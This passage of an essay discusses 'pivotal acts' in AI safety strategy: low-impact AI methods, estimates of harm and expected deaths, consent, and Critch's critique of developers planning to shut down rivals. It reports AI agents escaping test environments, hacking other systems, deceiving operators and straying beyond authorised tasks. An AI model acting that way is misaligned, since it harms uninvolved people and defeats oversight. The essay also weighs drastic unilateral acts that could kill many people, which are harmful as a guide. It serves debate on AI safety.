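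The penalty still has some use. At the highest λ that still makes the careful plan worthwhile, it would deter the AI from causing more than about 42 units of unwanted change for the same gain in reliability. But it would not deter anything smaller, and 42 units is many times the size of the whole small task. A penalty weak enough to allow a pivotal act can therefore deter only side effects that are large even compared with the act, or that bring the AI almost no advantage.

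Another problem is the baseline, the world in which the AI does nothing. MIRI expected that without a pivotal act some AGI would kill everyone. If the AI predicts the same, everyone dies in its baseline. Any people it killed along the way would then make little difference to the final comparison, while saving humanity would count as a vast change. A penalty that covered only the next few days would count those deaths, but it would miss harm that develops slowly.

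The quantilizer's guarantee fails for a different reason. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million leads to catastrophe. At q = 0.01, the chance of catastrophe is at most one in 10,000. Now suppose that one ordinary plan in a trillion would stop every dangerous AI project. The best 1% of a trillion plans is ten billion, so the AI has only a one in ten billion chance of picking the right one. To raise that to 50%, designers must set q at two in a trillion. The guarantee then allows a chance of catastrophe up to 500 billion times the ordinary one in a million. That gives a limit of 500,000, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

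More generally, q has to be about as small as the fraction of plans that are pivotal, and the guarantee helps only if catastrophic plans are much rarer than pivotal ones. That would require people going about their ordinary business to save the world by accident far more often than they wreck it.

Designers could start from a better collection, such as plans that careful experts wrote for this purpose. Pivotal plans would be much more common in it, but so would catastrophic ones, because the experts would be proposing powerful technology and drastic actions. Designers also have no record of such plans from which to estimate how often they go wrong. Dividing the act into many modest steps doesn't help much, because the permitted increase in risk multiplies with every step.

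### Exempting the intended change

The obvious solution is to penalise every change except the one people want. Some exemption is essential, because otherwise the AI would have reason to work against its own task. Arbital warns that the AI might carry out the pivotal act in the way least likely to succeed. It might even set up machines that produce hostile AIs at random, to cancel out the safety it had just created.

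But people also want many of the consequences of a completed task. When an AI paints cars pink, the owners should be free to notice and be surprised. But if designers exempt everything that follows from the cars being pink, they also exempt paint made of nanomachines that keep copying themselves. The most obvious difference between these consequences is that people would accept one and not the other. To tell them apart on that basis, the AI needs to know what people value, and measuring impact was meant to avoid having to teach it that.

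Arbital considers a rule that doesn't refer to values and penalises an AI for any effects except those that usually follow from the task. When an AI paints a car pink, the rule would let people see that the car is pink, since nearly every way of painting it has that effect, but would penalise using paint that spreads, which very few ways involve. However, the rule also exempts harmful effects if they are usual. Someone who tells an AI to shut down a nuclear power plant wants it to prevent a radiation leak even if shutdowns typically cause some leakage. The rule seems even less suitable for a pivotal act. If most ways of disabling the world's AI hardware would start a war, the AI could start one without penalty.

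Armstrong and Levinstein suggested narrower exemptions. One covers only the AI's message to its operators. The AI must keep its influence on everything else small, but the message itself can still be very dangerous. Another covers a result that could easily have happened by luck. For example, the AI recommends one of a thousand shares, and its operators later announce whether that share did best. A random choice would have succeeded one time in a thousand, so the AI only has to make a plausible outcome more likely. This works for picking shares but not for stopping every dangerous AI project, because no lucky guess would do that.

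Their most ambitious idea comes closer to a pivotal act. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people need two coordinates to aim a laser at it, so they ask a separate AI for each one. Each AI is designed to consider only the unlikely case in which the other never started, where the laser will miss no matter what answer it gives. Each can therefore give the right number and still expect to have hardly any impact. The two answers together save the world, while the penalty still discourages each AI from escaping or slipping something dangerous into its answer.

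The scheme is ingenious, but it relies on people having already built the laser and needing only two numbers. It also fails if the AIs can observe their surroundings. A robot that sees its partner at work still has to plan as if the partner were absent, and nobody can predict what it will do. An AI that has to find and disable hidden computers would need to observe much of the world, so the scheme suits acts that people can carry out themselves once they have a short answer.

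### Who supplies the list of what matters?

Arbital's fallback is to have the AI report every large effect it expects, in order of size, and let its operators decide which to allow. For curing cancer, a short list of permitted effects, such as a larger population and lower hospital incomes, might be enough. For a pivotal act, the list could run to thousands of entries on trade, politics and the daily lives of strangers. The operators would have to judge these within the few months that Yudkowsky thought a leading developer might have.

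Commenting on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano questioned whether teaching an AI to have low impact is any easier than teaching it what humans want. He doubted that an AI could follow an instruction to avoid harm without predicting what its user would call harm. He proposed an AI that usually predicts what instruction its user would give and only occasionally asks. He argued that its mistakes would mostly be harmless, because even a mediocre predictor could predict that people seldom give orders that will get them killed.

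A defender of low impact thought that learning enough about human values would probably be much harder than limiting impact. A low-impact AI can avoid harmless effects and ask unnecessary questions without endangering anyone. The defender also feared that a powerful search would find a proposal that the user would mistakenly approve and that would then kill the user. Christiano's answer looks stronger for pivotal acts than for the defender's own example, making burritos. A cook can safely be overcautious, but an AI reorganising the world will cause a great many effects even if it avoids every needless one, and someone has to judge them.

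An AI might also learn restraint from examples, without anyone defining it. Arbital called this much more nerve-racking than having a definition that had survived years of criticism. Soares expects that even an AI that had learned not to strip-mine the landscape in the video game Minecraft would lose its restraint at the sharp left turn, as it would lose trained shutdown behaviour.

The advantage of a task AGI over an AI with human values was that it would need to know much less about those values. If the exemption does need a list of what matters, the task AGI loses part of that advantage. It may keep the advantage if it only designs one machine in a closed room, where people can list the acceptable effects on a page or two, but it needs to know much more if it carries out the whole act in the open.

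### How well do agents keep to their tasks in 2026?

Developers of today's language-model agents mostly rely on other safeguards. They train models on human judgements of good behaviour, restrict what agents can access and require permission for risky steps. Training often penalises a model for straying too far from an earlier version of itself, which resembles a quantilizer's preference for ordinary actions. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to such agents. They found that greater safety made the agents somewhat less useful, and they considered the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

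Agents in 2026 finish most ordinary tasks without doing anything alarming, but they do not reliably stay within their instructions. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that its faults included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

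Hacking somebody else's computer is a side effect because it harms people who have nothing to do with the task. The incidents fit the theory that an agent will disregard whatever its goal leaves out, though these brief accounts do not establish why the agents acted as they did. The incidents are also somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI found its model's faults before releasing it, and none came close to the catastrophe that Yudkowsky expects from more capable systems.

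A pivotal act would require far greater reliability than ordinary work. If an agent oversteps its instructions in one task out of 10,000, a company might still use it to write software, because people can review the code and restore deleted files. But if a pivotal act consisted of 10,000 such tasks and the failures were independent, the agent would have a 63% chance of overstepping at least once. Whether that mattered would depend on which task it was and whether anyone could still undo the result.

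## How much damage would a pivotal act do?

An AI that oversteps its instructions is only one way for a pivotal act to hurt people. The act could do great harm even if the AI obeyed perfectly. Critics have four sources of harm in mind, though they seldom list them separately:

- The intended effect: if the AI destroys computers, people lose whatever they were using them for.
- Side effects: the AI also damages things its operators wanted it to leave alone, which no known method reliably prevents.
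- Failed alignment: the AI turns out to have aims of its own, and uses the power its makers gave it to kill everyone or take control.
- The aftermath: governments, companies and the public respond to the act, perhaps with war.

Planners could reduce any one of these harms, but often only by making another worse. Disabling chips for a month would do little lasting damage, but the AI would have to do it repeatedly, and governments would have time to fight back. Sparing hospital computers would require an AI clever enough to recognise them, and a cleverer AI is deadlier if its alignment fails. An act so mild that nobody retaliated would probably be too weak to stop every rival. The objection is therefore that any act strong enough to be pivotal will do great harm in at least one of these ways.

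A pivotal act need not be violent. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch lists ways a developer might shut down its rivals. It could hack into their systems and destroy their data, release tiny robots that wreck AI hardware without directly hurting anyone, or flood the media with campaigns to have competitors shut down by law. It could also demonstrate such powers and then bargain. Critch calls all of these forcible, even the non-violent ones, because they violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication.

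### If the GPUs melted

Melting every GPU, Yudkowsky's example, would do damage far beyond AI laboratories if somebody did it literally. Game consoles and nearly all phones and laptops contain GPUs, often on the same chip as the main processor. Hospitals use GPUs to turn raw scanner data into images, and forecasters use them to run weather models. Most people would lose their phones on the first day, and some patients would die because doctors could not diagnose them.

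Yudkowsky's more careful versions spare most of these devices. In one, nanomachines melt only the large GPU farms and prevent anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU. Phones would still work, but chatbots, coding assistants, many translation services and much scientific computing would stop. The people hurt would include workers whose employers depend on these services, blind people who use AI to describe their surroundings, and patients waiting for drugs that researchers were designing on the destroyed machines. The harm would be greater now than in 2021, when Yudkowsky first discussed the example with Ngo, because far more people rely on AI.

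The nearest real case, though much smaller than a pivotal act, came in early March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Government bodies also relied on the damaged services, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reported that millions of people in the Emirates could not pay for a taxi, order food or check a bank balance. The outage cut off the country's more than 11 million foreign workers from their main financial tools.

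Six months later, Amazon gave up on restoring data that customers had kept only in Bahrain. According to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), most customers of the Emirati sites had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach. After a worldwide pivotal act, customers would have no undamaged region to move to.

In one respect the comparison exaggerates the harm. The strikes disabled general-purpose data centres, and banks keep their accounts mostly on ordinary processors and storage drives. Machines that melted only GPUs would leave the accounts intact, but a cruder act might not. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who points out that an attacker can take a data centre fully offline by knocking out some of its chillers. Everything in the building would then stop, including systems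 unrelated to AI.

One LessWrong commenter described the choice of how much to destroy as a curve. Each additional computer destroyed would delay AGI further but do more harm to an economy that uses computers to run its supply chains. Destroying every computer would suspend AGI development indefinitely. The commenter doubted that melting GPUs would be enough, because large numbers of ordinary processors can do much of the same work. If so, the planners would also have to destroy ordinary computers, including those that banks and hospitals use.

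Even so, the intended effect would probably kill far fewer than a billion people. People lived without modern GPUs in 1990, although losing them suddenly is worse than never having had them. A misaligned AI or a war would be a more plausible cause of hundreds of millions of deaths.

### The billion-deaths standard

Yudkowsky, a defender of pivotal acts, wrote in his 2022 list that he would take an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This was his minimum standard for calling alignment solved, not a budget of acceptable deaths, and he called smaller chances of killing fewer people "a nice luxury". He thought almost all the difficulty lay in making extinction less than certain, and he expected that anyone who managed that could probably get the risk below 5% "with only slightly more effort".

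Soares adopted the standard in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* in October 2022. He argued that a developer who meets it has either built something too weak to be useful or solved most of alignment, in which case greatly reducing the risk should be easy. He compared this to finding a probabilistic circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. Running it 10,000 times and taking the majority answer raises the accuracy to about 98%.

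The comparison is limited because nobody can run a possibly lethal AGI 10,000 times and take a vote. Repetition also helps only if the errors are independent. If a developer has misunderstood how its AGI works, every copy will fail in the same way. But Soares offered the circuit only as a loose analogy, and his main point doesn't depend on it. He argues that people who know enough about an AGI's aims to give humanity a 50% chance of survival probably also understand much of what determines those aims, and can use that knowledge to improve the odds.

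However, they need time to use it. A developer that has reached 49% and believes a careless rival will catch up in three months may think it has to launch at once. It would then be applying only the minimum standard. We can also only guess whether 5% is achievable, because nobody has yet aligned an AGI to either standard.

Soares also rejected the precautionary principle, which he described as never taking a risk even when the benefits clearly dominate. Engineers do not treat safety as infinitely important, and he thought AI developers shouldn't either. He wanted them to use AI to bring about a very good long-run future without killing everyone along the way. A critic can accept this and still object that the standard covers only deaths the AGI causes, so a perfectly obedient AGI could meet it even if its operators started a nuclear war.

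### When would the gamble save lives?

One commenter on LessWrong's copy of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* thought Critch's arguments were true to some degree, but had not seen anyone calculate how all the arguments balance. One way to start is to calculate the expected deaths for each option by multiplying the number of deaths in each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adding up the results.

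Suppose 8.2 billion people are alive, and a developer must choose between launching its AGI and waiting. Launching carries a 50% chance of killing a billion people and otherwise kills nobody, so the expected loss is 0.5 billion lives. If waiting carries a risk w of extinction, its expected loss is 8.2w billion. Launching therefore costs fewer lives only if

w > 0.5 / 8.2 ≈ 6%

But "more than a billion" can also mean everyone, and Yudkowsky's standard allows any number of deaths below a billion. In the worst gamble that roughly fits his wording, the AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of killing a billion people. The expected loss is 4.1 + 0.5 = 4.6 billion lives, so launching is better only if waiting carries a risk of more than 56% that everyone dies.

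| What launching might do | Expected deaths | Launching costs fewer lives if the extinction risk of waiting is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a billion deaths, otherwise none | 0.5 billion | 6% |
| 50% chance that everyone dies, otherwise a billion deaths | 4.6 billion | 56% |
| 5% chance of a billion deaths, otherwise none | 0.05 billion | 0.6% |
| 5% chance that everyone dies, otherwise a billion deaths | 1.36 billion | 17% |

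Researchers' estimates of the danger fall on both sides of these thresholds. The philosopher Émile Torres cites Toby Ord, another philosopher, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years, and Yudkowsky, who puts the chance of annihilation above 95%. With Ord's figure, the developer should accept the gamble in the first row and refuse the one in the second, while with Yudkowsky's it should accept all four.

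The developer needs to know how likely extinction is if it holds back now, given who else is close to AGI and what governments are doing. Neither figure measures quite that. Ord's covers a whole century and includes catastrophes that leave survivors. Small errors in the estimate matter near a threshold. A developer that puts this risk at 10% when it is 5% will take the first gamble and lose about 90 million lives in expectation.

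The calculation also includes no harm from waiting unless it ends in extinction, and none from a delay without AI. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom objects to weighing only the dangers of superintelligence, because people also die if nobody builds it. About 60 million people die each year. If a well-aligned superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, an act that postponed it by ten years would lead to roughly another 0.6 billion deaths. Adding these deaths to the first gamble raises its threshold from 6% to about 13%. The correction is smaller if the AGI that performs the act can also cure diseases.

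### Future generations, leftover risk and other options

Counting people who have not yet been born changes the result more than anything else. Extinction would prevent all future lives, whereas humanity could eventually recover from a billion deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. The threshold for the first gamble falls from 6% to about 0.05%. The threshold for the second falls only from 56% to just over 50%, because that gamble carries a 50% chance of extinction. With enough future people in the sum, the billion deaths barely affect the result, which depends almost entirely on whether the act lowers the chance of extinction.

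Critics are most troubled by the defenders' reasoning about how much damage is acceptable. A Twitter user once asked Yudkowsky how many people were allowed to die to prevent AGI. He answered that there should be enough survivors in close contact to form a viable reproductive population, with room to spare and a sustainable food supply, because there would still be a chance of reaching the stars. He later deleted the post because he worried that some people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike. A LessWrong commenter discussing the episode had seen no evidence that he advocated one, but his answer uses the same long-run reasoning as Arbital's definition of a pivotal act.

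Philosophers disagree about whether to count possible people in this way. Someone who doesn't count them can still think extinction is especially bad, because people alive today want the world to go on after them and want what they have done to matter to somebody. One LessWrong commenter held this view and warned that giving moral weight to people who do not yet exist could justify making existing people suffer to create more people. On this view, extinction is worse than 8.2 billion separate deaths, but not so much worse that a billion deaths are negligible by comparison.

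The calculation so far assumes that a successful act ends the danger, but some acts, such as uploading fifty researchers, Arbital's example, would not. If a 10% risk of extinction remains after the act, the threshold rises from 6% to about 15% for the first gamble and from 56% to about 60% for the second. If a 50% risk remains, the threshold for the first gamble is 53%. An act that kills many people and leaves much of the danger in place is therefore very hard to justify, even by the defenders' own reasoning.

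The developer may also have a third option. For example, a treaty that killed no one and left a 5% risk of extinction would have an expected loss of 0.41 billion lives, slightly less than that of the first gamble. The developer should prefer the treaty even if doing nothing would mean almost certain extinction, because the right comparison is always with the best alternative. Yudkowsky could accept this, because his case never depended on the arithmetic. He thinks no such treaty is available.

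### The aftermath

Destroying chips does not destroy the knowledge of how to make them. In a LessWrong discussion of the plan to melt GPUs, one participant considered a cruder act, launching a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor factory on Earth. The participant argued that a generation later, people would have rebuilt the factories or found algorithms good enough to run an AGI on old hardware, and the world would face the same problem again. One reply was that even ten years is a great deal to someone who expects AI to kill everyone within two. However, the delay would save the world only if people used it to solve the problem.

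Governments would resist a pivotal act. Another participant asked Yudkowsky whether the team that melted the GPUs would have a major government behind it. If not, the participant expected that, as soon as the act occurred, the nearest authority would arrest the team, seize its AGI and force the team to use it for something else. Commenters on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* argued that every government would become an enemy and people would start to rebuild the chips, so the actor would have to defeat every army or govern the world.

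The events of March 2026 suggest why states would react so strongly. Kahn reports that the Pentagon's cloud networks run on the same commercial infrastructure that serves banks and ride-hailing apps, and several news organisations said the US military had used a commercial AI model on Amazon's cloud for intelligence work during its attacks on Iran. An act against the world's AI chips would therefore also be an attack on the armed forces of every major power. A nuclear-armed government whose military computers suddenly failed might not know who was responsible or what would come next, and might conclude that an enemy was blinding it before a first strike.

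Having to hold off the world's armies would affect MIRI's strategy as well as the death toll. A task AGI was meant for limited jobs, but this job requires an AI that understands military strategy, politics and deception, which are some of the abilities MIRI most wanted to leave out.

Yudkowsky's answer to the rebuilding problem is a lasting act, in which nanomachines stay in place and melt each new cluster. He wrote that this would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock". He thought that machines able to find and melt GPUs all over the world without hurting anyone could probably melt other things with little extra difficulty, or show that they could as a credible threat. An army might decide not to attack if its weapons could melt at any moment, so defence might require no fighting.

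The reply is somewhat persuasive, but permanent machines would create other problems. Chip designers would study what the machines looked for and try to disguise new AI chips as permitted ones. The machines would then have to destroy more and more kinds of computer, so the intended harm would grow each year. Someone would also have to control the unlock. And anyone who could threaten to melt any country's weapons would in effect rule the world, even if they rarely gave orders.

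Commenters also suggested that an AI could use propaganda to make people accept the act. Persuasion would do less physical damage, and people who sincerely agreed would have no reason to rebuild or retaliate. But it would have to work on nearly every government with a large army and keep working after elections, coups and leaks. That would take an AI skilled in the superhuman manipulation Yudkowsky had warned against. Agreement won by deception would also have very little moral value.

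Yudkowsky told the participant who had asked about governments that he didn't see how anyone would realistically get into a position to melt the GPUs, even with an aligned AI. The best he could imagine was that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would form an isolated team or make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. The participant doubted that a small state would be enough, because larger states would be tempted to seize the AGI and Singapore would face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure for destroying so much of other people's property. Yudkowsky agreed that keeping the situation stable immediately afterwards is part of the difficulty of a pivotal act, but he thought this part looked far less impossible than aligning the AI.

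Some of the other candidates would provoke less retaliation. An AI that scanned the brains of fifty volunteers would destroy nobody's property, and governments might not notice. But somebody might still have to use force later to stop developers who refused to use the uploaded researchers' solution. Rival states might also be alarmed to learn how much research one laboratory could suddenly do.

### A slower transition

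Lasting nanomachines are plausible only if the first AGI is far ahead of everything else. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd expects a slower transition, in which the leading AGI could not make such machines. It would have to sabotage existing projects by hacking into them, then monitor the world closely to prevent new ones. Herd thinks this could fail outright or escalate to nuclear conflict. A government would be more likely than a company to try it, but the risk of nuclear war would also be greater.

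A commenter saw a contradiction between Herd's claims that a pivotal act would be hard and that the first AGI to attack would probably win. The commenter argued that a successful first attack that prevented all rivals would itself be a pivotal act, so a pivotal act could not be so hard. Herd answered that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody. Because people know this, they may delay the act until it would be even bloodier.

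Herd also feared that the wrong people would act first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction and someone with more selfish plans may have much less trouble giving the order. This undermines the expected-loss calculation, which assumes that whoever launches the AGI is trying to save lives. If the least scrupulous owner of an AGI is the most likely to use it, a successful act could end in permanent tyranny, which would still count as a success if judged only by the number of deaths. After discussing the essay with readers, Herd concluded that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act anyway. Herd hoped they would declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits of their AI widely.

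### Killing, letting die and consent

Adding up deaths gives equal weight to a person the act kills and a person it fails to save, though many moral philosophers think the two are different. Most people believe that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, but that a driver may steer a runaway tram away from five people and towards one. A common explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee if the good they achieve is great enough, but may not use the harm as the means to that good.

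The GPU example fares better under the doctrine than one might expect. If a patient dies because a hospital scanner no longer works, the plan would have worked equally well had she lived. Killing chip engineers so that nobody could rebuild the factories, or threatening a city until its government handed over its computers, would be different, because the plan would depend on the deaths or the terror. But the aftermath could push the actor towards these methods once engineers had started to rebuild and governments had refused to give in.

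Defenders can reply that the victims would have died anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a traveller, Jim, who comes upon a captain about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to release the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought utilitarians reached their answer far too quickly, but he agreed that Jim should probably shoot. The captive he shoots would otherwise die minutes later with the rest. If a misaligned AI is about to kill everyone, the victims of a pivotal act are in a similar position.

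But Jim can see the rifles, whereas the developer has only a forecast, which many experts and most of the act's victims may reject. The excuse is stronger the more certain the disaster is. At Yudkowsky's 95%, the people the act killed would very probably have died anyway. At 10%, which is enough to justify the first gamble by expected deaths, there is a 90% chance that they would have lived. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die should therefore demand a much higher risk than the thresholds in the table before approving the act.

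Consent is a separate problem. Critch writes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that the plan would violate property laws and state boundaries. The property violations alone are fairly easy to excuse, since many legal systems let people pull down a house without the owner's permission to stop a fire from spreading through a city, and a GPU matters less than a home. But the owner can usually see the fire, and a court can later decide whether the danger was real. The act would also expose billions of people to a risk of death without their consent.

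The people at risk might agree if asked. If the deaths in the first gamble fell at random, each person would face about a 6% chance of dying, so anyone who thought waiting was more dangerous than that would have a selfish reason to accept. In practice, people who are ill, poor or close to military targets would be the most likely to die. Suppose all billion deaths fell among the two billion most vulnerable people. Each of them would face a 25% chance of dying, and everyone else would face none. If waiting carries a 15% risk of extinction, the act would reduce most people's risk of dying but increase it for these two billion, who could reasonably refuse.

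Holding such power over people is also objectionable, even if nobody uses it. One LessWrong commenter called an AI that could melt all the world's GPUs undeniably a weapon, even if not a lethal one. The commenter added that people do not like having weapons pointed at them, even when the maker says it is for their own good. In reply to a comment on his essay, Critch described a trade-off between maximising good results by acting alone and preserving boundaries and consent by working with others. He thought technical ability contributes more to the first and political ability more to the second. A developer with a very capable AI and no political support would be under the most pressure to ignore consent.

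### Who may decide?

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for use when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. One example is non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would do less collateral damage than explosives. But he objects to AGI developers making such plans for themselves, and he thinks their plans cause trouble long before anyone acts on them.

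A practical argument supports the same conclusion. If five groups could each carry out a pivotal act that would be a terrible mistake, and each judged carefully enough to have only a 10% chance of getting this wrong, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would go ahead. This assumes that their errors are independent and that any group can act alone. The most confident group effectively makes the decision, and under these conditions it is likely to be mistaken. Requiring several groups to agree would reduce this danger, but it would also make it easier to block an act that humanity needed.

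One critic of Critch's essay replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who favour pivotal acts generally imagine a world where most institutions do not take the danger seriously, and telling these people that the United Nations should do the job does not help if they cannot persuade it to. The critic still agreed that advocating aggressive unilateral action is dangerous, and thought the main disagreement was over whether institutions can be persuaded. On this reading, the moral objection is much weaker if every legitimate authority has had good evidence and failed to act, but not if a developer is only guessing that they would fail.

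Soares gave a fuller answer in *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but since none exists, he thinks the task of preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever is able to do it. He agrees that no small group should decide humanity's long-term future. He recommends that the group make no lasting decisions before handing over control, and that whatever process takes over leave room for moral progress. He thinks it would be as tragic for any modern company or nation to fix its morality in place for ever as it would have been for the ancient Romans. Soares is fairly optimistic about the handover, partly because he thinks people competent enough to align an AGI are more likely to see why they should give up control.

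A commenter objected that every method of combining people's values and letting them develop favours some values over others, so no method is neutral and choosing one is a moral decision. The same person's values might also develop in several directions from one starting point. The commenter didn't think it was a disaster that the founders would influence the future whatever they did, but wanted Soares to stop writing as if they could avoid it. Bensinger replied that people's moral views have already converged a good deal on large questions such as slavery. Where they still differ, he thought the universe was big enough for people to live in different ways.

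Bensinger's reply may be right about the distant future, when abundance makes compromise easy, but it doesn't help with the first decision, which the group must make before there is any abundance to share. Someone has to judge that the danger is great enough, choose the act and accept the deaths it may cause, on behalf of people who haven't been consulted. Even if the group gives up its power afterwards, anyone the act killed will have had no say in it.

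## Does planning a pivotal act make the world more dangerous?

Critch's main point in *Pivotal Act Intentions*, published in April 2022, is that a company's plan for a pivotal act can do harm even if the company never gets the chance to carry it out. He thought defenders weighed only the act and forgot the years before it, when somebody would have to build an organisation around the intention to shut down everyone else.

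### Distrust, haste and fear

The trouble starts with hiring, because an organisation planning a pivotal act needs people who will take a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, or at least tolerate one. Such people find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which then stop wanting to work with them.

Critch expected the same attitude to damage relations inside the organisation. As the organisation grows and exchanges staff with other companies, it becomes less clear who "we" are. A new employee who voices an opinion that is common outside the organisation may look like someone who will betray the plan. If the team ever gets a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down or prepare a defence, which is a bad state of mind for deciding whether an AGI is safe.

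Rival companies react too. If they believe the winner will take everything, they race to keep some control over the future and to apply their own theories of safety. They may also fear for their staff, because a raid on their hardware could go wrong and hurt people. Critch thought both reactions would make companies more desperate and more willing to take risks. He worried even about jokes, because an outsider would struggle to tell them from serious plans. He had often heard people say that a laboratory should melt the chip factories as soon as it had AGI. Many backed down when he pressed them, but at least a dozen did not.

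The organisation would struggle to keep its plan secret, according to one commenter on the essay, who doubted that pivotal acts were feasible at all. To build the first nanomachines, the team would need a factory full of custom equipment, an army of contractors and tens of thousands of electronic parts, some of which took a year to arrive during the chip shortage. Competitors would notice, and technicians would boast in bars. Another commenter replied that nanomachines might assemble themselves from cheap ingredients, as living things do, but the original commenter answered that somebody would still have to build the first one.

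Critch offered predictions but no case histories. OpenAI's history provides some evidence. In September 2017 two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to a third, Elon Musk, that they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". So people building a competitor feared that one developer could dominate. But Hassabis had announced no plan to shut anyone down. This supports another commenter's objection to Critch, that companies already had so many reasons to race that an intention to carry out a pivotal act would add little.

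### Who should hold the off switch?

Critch proposes that humanity should be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, which he calls "Idea A". He rejects "Idea B", in which AGI developers build the means to do this themselves. The device might be the same, but a company has more to fear when its competitor decides what counts as an emergency. Having an AGI design or carry out the attack adds another danger, because the AGI might be deceiving its operators.

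Yudkowsky replied that Idea A was obviously impossible, and called it a story about what people would not need to do in a brighter world. Critch answered that he might bet the same way if he were looking at humanity from outside, but he still thought it unproductive to give up on getting mainstream institutions to cooperate.

Another participant suggested that a research group could combine the two ideas. A reader found this reasonable but pointed out that the group would have to decide when to fall back on Idea B, and might do so very early. Its rivals would have nearly as much to fear as if it had adopted Idea B from the start.

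Yudkowsky later proposed something closer to Idea A. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he called in *TIME* in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI, and said member states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. States would threaten force openly, to enforce a published rule, and a developer could avoid attack by obeying it.

### Wentworth's demand for a comparison

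John Wentworth accepted that a company aiming for a unilateral pivotal act would cause problems, but objected that Critch had listed these problems without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to carry out an effective act together. Wentworth thought aiming for a unilateral act made success multiple orders of magnitude more likely, even after allowing for how others would react.

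Critch replied that Wentworth was still analysing the act without the intentions that lead up to it. He said nobody could build such a project without spreading fear and panic among other laboratories and institutions. Wentworth answered that this was another downside, and that Critch still had not made the comparison.

Wentworth is right that a list of costs doesn't settle the matter. But his own estimate is very bold, and he gave no calculation for it. If a unilateral plan had a 5% chance of success and a joint one were a hundred times less likely to work, the joint plan would succeed one time in 2,000. Comparing chances of success also leaves out what happens when a plan fails. A simple formula includes it:

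risk of extinction with the plan = (1 − s) × (r + d)

Here s is the chance that the plan succeeds, r is the risk of extinction without it, and d is how much the plan increases that risk if it fails, for example by making rivals hurry. The formula treats success as removing all the risk, which favors the plan. Suppose s is 5% and r is 50%. The plan then helps only if d is below about 2.6 percentage points, so a fairly small increase in racing would cancel its benefit.

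Now suppose r is 95%, as Yudkowsky believes. Even if a failed plan made extinction certain, the total risk would be 0.95 × 1, or 95%, the same as before. Someone this pessimistic has almost nothing to lose by frightening rivals. The harms Critch describes matter much more to people who think humanity has an even chance of surviving without a pivotal act, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

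### Using a chance that arises

The blogger Scott Alexander took a middle position. He agreed that it wasn't necessarily a good idea to found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but he thought someone who was already able to carry one out should perhaps do it. Being in that position would be evidence that other developers were close behind, that AI was advancing quickly, and that regulation had failed, since it had not stopped this developer.

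He proposed a norm that good people who happen to get such an AI should use it. He did not think this would speed up the race. He reasoned that bad people would seize power with or without the norm, and that good people would have no reason to race each other because they would be equally happy for another good person to succeed.

One reader doubted that the opportunity would reveal so much. An AI might spend a month finding a few software bugs and produce something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, without showing that AI was advancing especially fast. The commenter who had described the nanomachine factory replied that Stuxnet probably took two states to build, targeted one known type of equipment, and still destroyed only about 10% of the centrifuges. A worm that had to stop every AI project would have to work on many kinds of computer, some of them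 disconnected from the internet, and most companies keep backups and spare hardware.

Alexander's distinction removes some of Critch's problems, because a company with ordinary aims can hire ordinary people and cooperate with others. It does less to reduce fear, because if everyone knows that a good developer who gets far enough ahead is expected to disable the others, each company has to worry about whoever is ahead. The norm also depends on companies recognising each other as good, and the founders of OpenAI did not trust Hassabis enough for that.

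Alexander was more concerned that a team would rush into the act without being sure its AI was aligned. He thought the team should decide by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, comparing the risk of acting now with the risk that somebody else builds an unaligned AI while the team waits. He asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased in making this comparison.

### The unilateralist's curse

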